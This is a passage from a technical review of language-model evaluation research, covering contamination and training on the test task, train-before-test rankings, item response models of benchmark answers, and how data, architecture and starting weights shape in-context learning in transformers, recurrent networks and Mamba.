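| Examples in further training | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid images it failed to answer |
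| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The automatic judge that produced these figures overestimates the problem, since people agreed with only about 60% of its positive verdicts. The differences between rows are still far too large to dismiss, and they must come from the training examples because the architecture did not change. The model learned to decline mainly in the situations it had trained on.

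The jump after training on valid images fits the argument that ordinary data teaches a model to answer regardless. A simpler explanation for part of the jump is that the valid examples may have taught the model to give short, direct answers, which leave no room for remarking that the image is blank. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original model to answer directly, its overall rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9% without any training.

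They also applied the full method to ten models. One of them, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, keeps image tokens out of the text sequence and passes them to the language model through separate layers. It answered without valid evidence 70.6% of the time before the training and 12.2% after it, well within the range of the other models. The problem can therefore occur even when image and text tokens are not mixed in one sequence. Size seems to help, since the rate fell from 45.0% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 28.1% in the 72-billion-parameter version. The training lowered it much further, to about 10% in the largest version.

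Learning to decline did not make the models better at using valid images. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.2% before the training and 56.7% after it.

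## Ranking language models with unequal exposure to the test task

The language models on a leaderboard were usually trained on different text, and developers seldom disclose what it was. One model may have been trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions and another on none. If the first scores higher on a multiple-choice test, the difference may reflect greater knowledge or only greater skill at this kind of test. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by giving every model the same training for the task before testing, or by leaving the models as they are and fitting a statistical model to the pattern of right and wrong answers.

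### Leaked questions and similar exercises

Contamination means that questions from the test were in the training data, so a model can score well by remembering the answers. Training on the test task means that the training data contained similar exercises, such as multiple-choice questions from other exams. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the second term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and do not consider the practice cheating. Developers deliberately add question-and-answer exercises to pretraining, and some choose their mix of training text by checking which one raises benchmark scores.

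Li and Flanigan (2024) found early signs of exposure to test tasks in *Task Contamination*. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets and counted how often a model did better than always giving the most common answer. Models did so more often on datasets released before the models' training data was collected. They also found 33 examples of a sentence-inference task in the training data of Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. Such gains could have other causes, though. Alpaca, another model built on LLaMA, gained 24.2 points on a dataset even though they found no examples of it in Alpaca's training data.

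Developers try to prevent contamination by deleting training documents that match benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a typical filter, which looks for runs of eight words that also occur in a benchmark. It flagged at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the training data. Such filters miss paraphrases and translations, so the developers of Nemotron 3.5 also compared the meaning of texts. They removed about 0.09% of their post-training data (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

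In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded versions of benchmark problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. When they ran published filters on the reworded problems, no single filter caught more than 6.5% of them.

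A model can also gain from exercises that match no test question, so a better filter would not solve the problem. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy there rose from 66% to 87%, close to the 88% it reached on the half used for training. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how to handle this kind of question. Part of the gain may come from the training examples' worked solutions, which a stronger model had written.

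In a more realistic version, the 10,000 training examples included four restatements of each training question, and accuracy on the other half of the questions was still 10 to 11 points higher than without the restatements. Restated MuSR problems made up 5% of the training set, which may still be unrealistically high. A filter could prevent such gains only by deleting every exercise that resembles a benchmark, including many that teach useful skills.

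### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model plenty of practice on the test task. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, so the organisers let everyone train at altitude.

They compared 56 base models, which have had no chat training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Since larger models trained on more text usually score higher, the researchers first allowed for pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. They estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted this equation:

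accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + δN

Here C is the compute and r is the score from guessing. Below the threshold c, a model does no better than guessing. Above it, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so δ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. The researchers chose that date because developers had by then begun to report practices that may amount to training on the test task.

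Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same exercises, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads became small and statistically insignificant, mainly because the older models improved much more. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking.

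As a check, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies improved by slightly more than the newer models' lead, and the difference disappeared when both groups received further training.

Newer models' lead on MMLU seems to come mostly from the multiple-choice format. They had no significant lead on a cloze version of the test, in which the prompt omits the answer options and the evaluator checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze form, newer models had a significant lead only after the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Memorised test questions are therefore an unlikely explanation for the lead.

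The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model fine-tuned on 600,000 solved problems can learn mathematics as well as the format of the test. The newer models may have been better at mathematics before fine-tuning because they had already trained on similar problems. Equal scores after fine-tuning show that the older models could catch up, but not that the original difference was due only to format.

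Fine-tuning also affected emergence, the sudden jumps in ability as compute increases. On MMLU, older models scored near chance up to about 10²² operations of pretraining compute and then improved quickly. After training on 64,000 exercises, improvement began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as much. The logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. The jump on MMLU remained under a score that uses the probabilities models assign to answers, although other researchers had attributed such jumps to scoring answers as either right or wrong. Much of the jump probably occurs because models reach the scale at which they learn the multiple-choice format from ordinary text.

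### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2026) extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which don't overlap with its test questions, and used a third set to choose the best of several versions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They use "potential" to mean a model's score after fine-tuning.

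To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks on average ranked 24% of the pairs of models in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the mathematics benchmarks, which should measure similar skills, agreed only moderately before fine-tuning (0.55, compared with 0.84 afterwards).

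A single number for each model explained 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after. Models pretrained with more compute tend to have a higher number. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of the agreement may come from ranking large models above small ones. The choice of benchmarks may also favour the method, because the researchers dropped five on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning.

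Fine-tuning does not seem to have created the new order. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. The base models' ranking on this measure agreed well with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78).

However, the method does not separate architecture from data, because models given the same final training still differ in size, pretraining text and recipe as well as design.

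### Choosing the exercises

Giving models equal practice on the test task requires suitable training data. Wang and Heckel (2026) object in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the result depends on which data is chosen. For example, MMLU's training set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, while its test set measures knowledge. Some benchmarks have no training set.

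Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Scores are therefore sensitive to the exercises, but the experiment used only one model, so it does not show that rankings are. The MMLU example is also less damaging than it looks, since fine-tuning on the mismatched set removed the newer models' lead on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, perhaps by giving the older models the practice with the format that they lacked.

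Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The method has two stages:

1. The model practises on the single example and receives a reward for the right answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It answers each test question 32 times, without access to the answer key, and receives a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer.

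The second stage trains on the test questions, so the researchers checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. Changing the single example moved the score by less than 1 point. Across the models tested, the rank correlation between GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

The method also changed comparisons between base models and versions tuned for reasoning. On MATH500, the base Llama-3.2-3B model rose from 0.6% before the procedure to 40.5% after it, while a tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, which cut the tuned version's lead from 49.4 points to 5.8. The earlier scores come from published papers, and the tuned version's score fell, so different testing conditions may explain part of the change. Still, training without an answer key can hardly teach a model much new mathematics,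 so the base model must already have had most of what it needed to solve these problems.

Some differences between models remained after the procedure. Those trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead. When the researchers skipped the first stage on a medical diagnosis test, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because identical answers always earn the reward. The method is unsuitable for writing code, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness.

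### Potential and present performance

Potential is useful to someone who plans to train a model further. *No Second Run* (2026) measures a related quantity, how much training data different base models need to reach the same score. It reports that the models' scores before this training do not fully capture these differences.

Someone who uses a model as released needs to know how well it works now. If it fails because it cannot handle the required format, knowing that training could fix this is little help. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend measuring potential alongside ordinary scores. Outsiders also find many commercial models hard to fine-tune, so they often cannot measure these models' potential.

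But an ordinary score may also mislead this user. Training on multiple-choice questions raises a model's MMLU score but does little for someone who asks open questions, while training on mathematics problems helps anyone who needs such problems solved. The adjustment removes both advantages. To find out which one matters, a user has to test the model on the work it will do, in the same format.

### Estimating ability from patterns of answers

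The statistical alternative needs no further training. Item response models come from educational and psychological testing, and they use each answer rather than only the total score. A common version predicts the chance that a model answers a question correctly from three numbers:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which controls how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

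Suppose two models have abilities of 1 and 0, and a question has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. For the stronger model, a(θ − b) = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, so its chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. For the weaker model, the same calculation gives −1 and a chance of 0.27. The table compares this question with one that is equally difficult but discriminates less.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
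| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Discrimination 0.5 | 56% | 44% | 12 points |

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that researchers estimate each model's ability, and each question's difficulty and discrimination, by choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. With 100 models and 1,000 questions, they estimate 100 abilities, 1,000 difficulties and 1,000 discriminations from 100,000 answers.

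This version assumes that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly, using the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two variants of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 right answers in total. On one task, however, the first was about 30 points more accurate when the right option was A, and the second was about 35 points more accurate when it was C.

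Luo and colleagues added a term for each model's tendency to do better when a particular answer is correct. Leaving this term out of the scores moved the ranks of another two models, whose totals differed by 14 right answers, by hundreds of places in opposite directions. A ranking can thus depend heavily on answering habits that have little to do with reasoning.

Other versions score each model on several abilities. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analyses 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without information about what each benchmark should measure, the method found two main abilities, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a social-bias test that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean a model failed to follow the question.

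BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers the researchers had held back, compared with 70% for a simpler method that used each model's average on the benchmark. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on such questions. The two abilities also depend on the choice of benchmarks, ten of which came from a safety suite.

### Benchmark, contributor and architecture

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined how much of the variation in scores is associated with each recorded feature of a model. They used more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. The second column of figures comes from a version of the analysis that accounts for model size.

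| Source of variation | Share | Share, with size included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Type of tuning or deployment | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Interactions between these | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% | 11.3% |

The benchmark's share mostly reflects differences in difficulty between tests, which do not affect the ranking on any one test. "Contributor" means the source of a submission, and it stands for everything that submissions from one source have in common, including unrecorded training data and tuning methods. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading it as the effect of a person or team.

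Most designs on the leaderboard are similar transformers, so the 4% attributed to architecture does not show that design hardly matters. Many entries are also modified copies of a few base models, so models with the same architecture label often share pretrained weights too. Contributor's lead over architecture shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.5 when the analysis includes size. The interactions together are larger than either factor.

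Hardy and colleagues also fitted an item response model in which each model has a general ability and a special ability for each benchmark:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − b)))

Here θ₀ is the general ability and θₖ is the special ability for benchmark k. The question has a separate discrimination for each ability. When models were ranked by general ability, about 90% of those in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

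### What the answers cannot identify

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty does not change the predicted chances, and neither does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Researchers have to fix the scale by convention, so an ability of zero does not mean a model has no ability.

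A question's difficulty and discrimination can also change. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares estimates for translated versions of the same MMLU questions. The rank correlation of their discriminations averaged only about 0.10, so a question that separates models well in one language may not do so in another. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that statisticians developed the standard methods for.

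The main limitation for comparing models is that their answers do not show where an ability came from. If practice on similar exercises helps a model as much as an extra 0.5 of ability would on every question, the formula assigns it an ability 0.5 higher. A better architecture that gave the same gain would produce the same pattern of answers.

Estimating a separate ability for each benchmark does not remove this ambiguity. In Hardy and colleagues' results, the special ability for IFEval, a test of following instructions, did not rise with model size but was much higher in models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning. Those models may be better at following instructions in general, or they may have been trained on the kind of instruction that IFEval contains. Researchers would need to know what the models were trained on, or train them all on the same instructions of that kind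 and test them again.

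## Learning from examples in the prompt: data and architecture varied together

Researchers who train small networks from scratch can vary both the training data and the architecture, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial model. They have used such networks to study in-context learning, the ability to use examples in a prompt without any change to the network's weights. If a prompt reads "blicket 7, dax 2, blicket", a model that continues with "7" has learned the pairing from the prompt, because the words are invented. In-weights learning is the ordinary kind, in which training stores the answer in the weights. A model relies on it to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

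In-context learning became prominent with GPT-3, a large language model, while transformers were replacing recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it. The ability might have come from the new architecture or from some property of the training text.

### Sequences that allow two strategies

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested both explanations with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn 20 times. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network has to predict. Each character keeps the same label throughout training.

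The main property they varied was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear in clusters. A rare surname, for example, may appear ten times in one news article. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight examples show the same character as the query, and another three show a second character so that the network can't succeed by repeating the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, all the images are random, so the examples seldom help.

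A network can solve a bursty sequence by looking back at the examples or by remembering the character's label from earlier training. Both strategies give the same answer, so training accuracy cannot show which one a network uses. Chan and colleagues separated them with two tests:

- **In-context learning.** The sequence shows two characters that were absent from training, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The answer is available only from the examples. The researchers compared only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so guessing gives 50%.
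- **In-weights learning.** The characters and labels are the ones used in training, but the query's character is not among the eight examples. Guessing is right about once in 1,600 tries.

### Which data made transformers learn in context

A larger share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. With the share fixed at 90%, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, as did a further increase to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. The network with 1,600 characters had memorised less even after the same number of exposures to each character, so seeing each character less often in a larger set does not fully explain the weaker memorisation.

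Giving each character several possible labels also favoured in-context learning, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence. Using all 20 drawings of a character instead of one favoured it too. This surprised the researchers, since varied drawings make the task harder, but the variation hampered memorisation more than it hampered the use of examples.

Later work helps explain the effect of burstiness. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves that, in a simplified problem with many irrelevant examples, the training signal towards in-context learning is proportional to the number of relevant repeats. *Contrast Matters* (2026) extends the idea to real language tasks and finds that the examples in a prompt must also differ from one another, or the model may learn to copy labels indiscriminately. In the Omniglot sequences, the second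 repeated character provides that contrast.

In these experiments, whatever strengthened one kind of learning weakened the other. Language models plainly do both, so Chan and colleagues looked for data that would allow it. They made some characters much more common than others, following a Zipf distribution:

P(character of rank x) ∝ 1 / x^α

With α = 1, the most common character appears ten times as often as the tenth most common. With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the networks learned in context but memorised almost nothing. With a high α, they memorised the ten most common characters and lost in-context learning. At α = 1, which is roughly the value for words in natural languages, they learned in context and memorised the common characters, but never the rare ones.

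This coexistence partly results from the scoring. When the researchers allowed all labels as answers, the networks trained at α = 1 chose a label from the prompt less often, and their in-context scores were relatively lower. The 16-category cue-conflict test for image classifiers has the same weakness.

### The same sequences with recurrent networks

Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with a simple recurrent network or an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. The training data had 1,600 characters and 90% bursty sequences. They matched the networks for depth and width, and tried 15 combinations of learning rate and warm-up schedule for each design at each of two depths, for 90 runs in all. No recurrent network rose above chance on the in-context test. The transformers also equalled or slightly beat the recurrent networks on the in-weights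 test, so better memorising does not explain the recurrent networks' failure.

| In-context test | No bursty sequences | 90% bursty, 1,600 characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | chance | well above chance |
| Recurrent network | not reported | chance |

*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) later filled the empty cell by testing recurrent models without bursty sequences. None of its 13 architectures, including three recurrent ones, learned in context without such sequences. With three cells at chance and one above it, the interaction equals the transformer's whole gain. Averaging each factor's effect over the other would credit half of the gain to the data and half to the architecture, although neither produces any of it alone.

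The architectures were less closely matched than their equal depth and width suggest. The 12-layer transformer had 831,479 parameters and the 12-layer LSTM had 627,959, about a quarter fewer. Comparing them at equal width may also be unfair, because a recurrent network has to fit all earlier input into its hidden state, whereas a transformer can attend to each earlier item, though its accuracy may depend on the item's position.

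### In-context learning without a transformer

Lee and colleagues repeated the character experiment with more varied settings, and some recurrent networks did learn in context. They also gave the networks an easier task, recalling pairs of symbols from the prompt. The pairs change every time, so memorising them during training cannot help. The table shows accuracy on the hardest version of that task after 31 examples, and on the character task with 90% bursty sequences, where guessing gives 50%.

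| | Symbol pairs, best run | Symbol pairs, average run | Characters, best run at its peak | Characters, same run at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, Llama 2 design | 80% | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Transformer, GPT-2 design | 80% | 79% | 94% | 70% |
| Mamba (state-space model) | 80% | 80% | 94% | 93% |
| GRU (recurrent) | 71% | 24% | 82% | 57% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 74% | 16% | 67% | 48% |
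| Simple recurrent network | 40% | 11% | 68% | 53% |

Recurrent networks can learn in context, as the best runs show, but the average runs indicate that they usually don't. Chan and colleagues' result therefore describes how these networks normally behave rather than a limit on what the architecture can do.

Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to luck in their search over settings, but two other differences between the studies may have contributed. Chan and colleagues used 2 or 12 layers with a width of 64, while Lee and colleagues also tried intermediate depths and recurrent networks up to 224 units wide, which can hold more in memory. The GRU, which did best, was not in the earlier study.

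Whether an architecture learns in context also depends on the task. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, note that Xie and colleagues had already found in-context learning in LSTMs in 2021, on artificial language. (Lee and colleagues' introduction swaps this finding with Chan and colleagues'.) RetNet, an alternative to the transformer, was among the strongest architectures in Lee and colleagues' study when the answer could be found only in the prompt. On the character task, where it could memorise instead, it learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs. An architecture can thus be capable of in-context learning but seldom develop it when the data allows another solution.

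Tong and Pehlevan tested multilayer perceptrons, plain networks with neither attention nor a running memory. In their version of the character task, the items are points in eight dimensions, grouped into clusters with fixed labels. Given the same amount of computation, the perceptrons learned in context about as well as transformers. They also switched from memorising to using the examples as the number of clusters grew, though they needed somewhat more clusters than transformers did. A perceptron receives the whole sequence at once, so it does not face a recurrent network's memory problem. But on a second task, predicting a number from a linear relationship shown in the prompt, perceptrons failed once the prompt held more than 26 examples.

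Attention is therefore not necessary for in-context learning, but other parts of the design may be. In Mamba, the current input determines what is stored, a feature called selection that an older state-space model, S4, lacks. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) proves that a one-layer Mamba can learn linear regression in context and concludes, from a comparison with S4, that selection is essential. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this conclusion, since S4's best run on the characters peaked at 56%, compared with 94% for Mamba.

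### The ability can fade

In the table above, the GPT-2 design fell from 94% to 70% as training continued, and the GRU fell almost to chance. A comparison of architectures can therefore depend on when the researchers stop training.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined this decline in a two-layer transformer trained only on bursty sequences. One of their tests swaps familiar labels. If character X had label 24 in training and Y had 25, the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then ends with X as the query. Early in training the network output 25, the label given in the prompt, but by the end it output 24, the label it had memorised.

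However, the network still needed the prompt, because it barely beat chance when the right label was missing from it. It chose whichever label in the prompt it had learned for that character during training. Chan and colleagues' two tests would not detect this mixed strategy, because a network that uses it does badly on both.

The two strategies use many of the same components. The second layer hardly changed during the switch, while the first layer stopped linking each label to the image before it. Singh and colleagues also found that changing the data could prevent the decline. In-context learning persisted when one of the examples in the prompt was exactly the same drawing as the query, instead of another drawing of the same character.

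*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity to explain why a network would learn a strategy and then abandon it. In one of the paper's tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and predicts the next ball. It can memorise the urns and work out which one is in use, or it can count the balls so far, which works for any urn. Memorising predicts the training data better but is more complex, and networks tend to learn simple solutions first. The transformers memorised when there were few urns and counted when there were many. For numbers in between, they counted first and memorised later.

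*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) compares how much training text each solution needs for a similar problem with K symbols and D topics. Counting belongs to a family of rules with K² adjustable numbers, whereas memorising the topics takes D(K − 1). The error due to limited data is proportional to how many adjustable numbers there are, divided by the amount of training text. With 10 symbols and 1,000 topics, counting has 100 and memorising has 9,000, so memorising needs about 90 times as much text to reduce this error to the same level. Adding topics delays memorising but not counting, which is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that more characters favour in-context learning.

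It is unclear whether models always switch to memorising eventually. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the time until the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of training tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above some number of tasks the switch never happens. With more than about 256 training tasks, its transformer could memorise only some of them, and a linear extrapolation suggests that it would memorise none with more than about 5,000.

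### Starting weights as a separate cause

Networks with the same architecture and the same data can behave differently because they start from different weights. Singh and colleagues trained their transformer on sequences that allowed only the mixed strategy, then switched it to the usual bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched late. The architecture and the new data were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the weights at the time of the switch.

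Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained a 4-layer transformer on the character task and copied layers to extend it to 8 and then 12. The grown network kept more in-context learning and memorised less than a transformer that had 12 layers from the start. Both ended with the same architecture, so the final architecture cannot explain the gap. When they reassigned the labels in every sequence, which makes memorising useless, both networks reached almost 100%, though the grown network got there sooner.

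The effect also appeared in language models of 3 billion parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The grown model's lead on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, widened to about 7 points as the prompt included more worked examples.

*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared random starting weights with ones found by meta-learning, across 430 models. Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks to find starting weights from which it can learn a new task quickly. The network still adjusts its weights to each new task, so this is not in-context learning, but the experiment tests the same kind of claim about architecture.

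The table covers two of their tasks. In one, the network learns a concept such as "red and striped" from 10 labelled pictures. In the other, it learns to recognise 20 new Omniglot characters from five drawings of each. Networks with random starting weights took 200 training steps on the new task, and those with meta-learned weights took one.

| | Concepts, random start | Concepts, meta-learned start | Characters, random start | Characters, meta-learned start |
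| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | 77.5% | 93.5% | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 84.2% | 93.7% | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 81.8% | 94.6% | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 80.7% | 94.3% | 11.9% | 89.6% |

On concepts, the spread between the architectures shrank from 6.7 points to 1.1. On characters, the convolutional network's lead over the transformer shrank from 61.7 points to 5.3. Most of the original gap on characters came from the combination of the architecture with random starting weights and ordinary training. Someone who had compared only the randomly initialised networks would probably have concluded instead that transformers are unsuited to learning characters from a few drawings.

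The LSTM is an exception, which the researchers understate in their summary. It did better on characters, but the gap between it and the convolutional network grew slightly, from 65.3 points to 68.9. The method also learns how far and in which direction to move each weight, so the gains do not come from the starting weights alone.

A difference between two trained networks is therefore weak evidence of an architectural limit unless it persists across changes in starting weights, tuning and length of training. The clearest limits follow from the design, as with DAM, the sentence-inference model that ignores word order. The recurrent networks' failure on Omniglot is a weaker kind of difference, because they usually fail under ordinary training but a few runs succeed.

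Even with good starting weights, architectures perform differently on unfamiliar tasks. When Bencomo and colleagues restricted meta-learning to ancient alphabets, the transformer's accuracy on new characters fell from 89.6% to 55.4%, and the convolutional network's only from 94.9% to 89.8%. In a test of remainders after division, they used divisors up to 20 for meta-learning and 21 to 40 for testing. Every architecture failed, with average squared errors above 50, compared with less than 0.3 on the familiar divisors. The LSTM, which had the smallest error on the familiar divisors, had the largest on the new ones.

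## Transformers and state-space models trained on the same text

The character experiments used small networks and artificial training sequences. Researchers have also compared architectures, mostly transformers and state-space models such as Mamba, after training them on ordinary text. The results seem to conflict. In studies of how well models predict text, the training data matters far more than the architecture, but the architecture can determine whether a model succeeds at tests that require copying or looking something up in the prompt.

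### Two kinds of memory

Each attention layer of a transformer stores a key and a value for every token read so far. The key helps the network find the token later, and the value holds the content to be retrieved. This store grows with the text, so the network can go back to any earlier token.

A state-space model instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at each token. In simplified form:

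h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t

y_t = C·h_t

Here x_t is the current token's vector, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A controls how much of the old state is kept, B controls what the new token adds, and C controls what the network reads out. With selection, Mamba can store a name and skip a filler word, but it cannot recover anything the state has lost.

*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for models with a billion parameters and 8,000 tokens of text, the transformer's store takes up 256 MiB and Mamba's state 13.4 MiB. Doubling the text would double the size of the transformer's store but not change the size of Mamba's state.

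### Loss-to-loss scaling

A language model's loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the loss.

If you plot a model's loss on one dataset against its loss on another, and repeat this for many sizes and stages of training, the points tend to fall on a smooth curve. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, described such curves with a shifted power law:

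L_y(f) ≈ K · (L_x(f) − E_x)^κ + E_y

- f is a model with a given number of parameters, trained on a given number of tokens from one pretraining dataset.
- L_x(f) and L_y(f) are its losses on datasets x and y.
- E_x and E_y are the losses that would remain on x and y if the model and its pretraining data were unlimited. The researchers estimate them separately.
- K and κ are fitted to the points. K sets how steep the curve is and κ how much it bends.

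With κ = 1, the curve is a straight line. If E_x = 2, E_y = 3 and K = 1.5 as well, a model with a loss of 3.0 on x should have a loss of 4.5 on y, and one with a loss of 2.5 on x should have a loss of 3.75 on y.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six datasets, all with the same architecture. They did not expect their formulas for translating results between training datasets to hold if the architecture changed.

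### What moves the line

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested what changes the curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training). Some came from published models and the rest from Llama and Mamba models they trained themselves, most with about 420 million parameters. They changed one setting at a time, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new models fell on the original curve.

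Changing the pretraining data moved the line a lot, while replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model, barely moved it. Changes to depth, width, context length, learning rate, schedule and weight decay had almost no effect.

The table shows the losses of their larger models after about 8 billion tokens. The Pile here is a version without copyrighted text.

| Training data | Same collection, Mamba | Same collection, Llama | Five tests, Mamba | Five tests, Llama |
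| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

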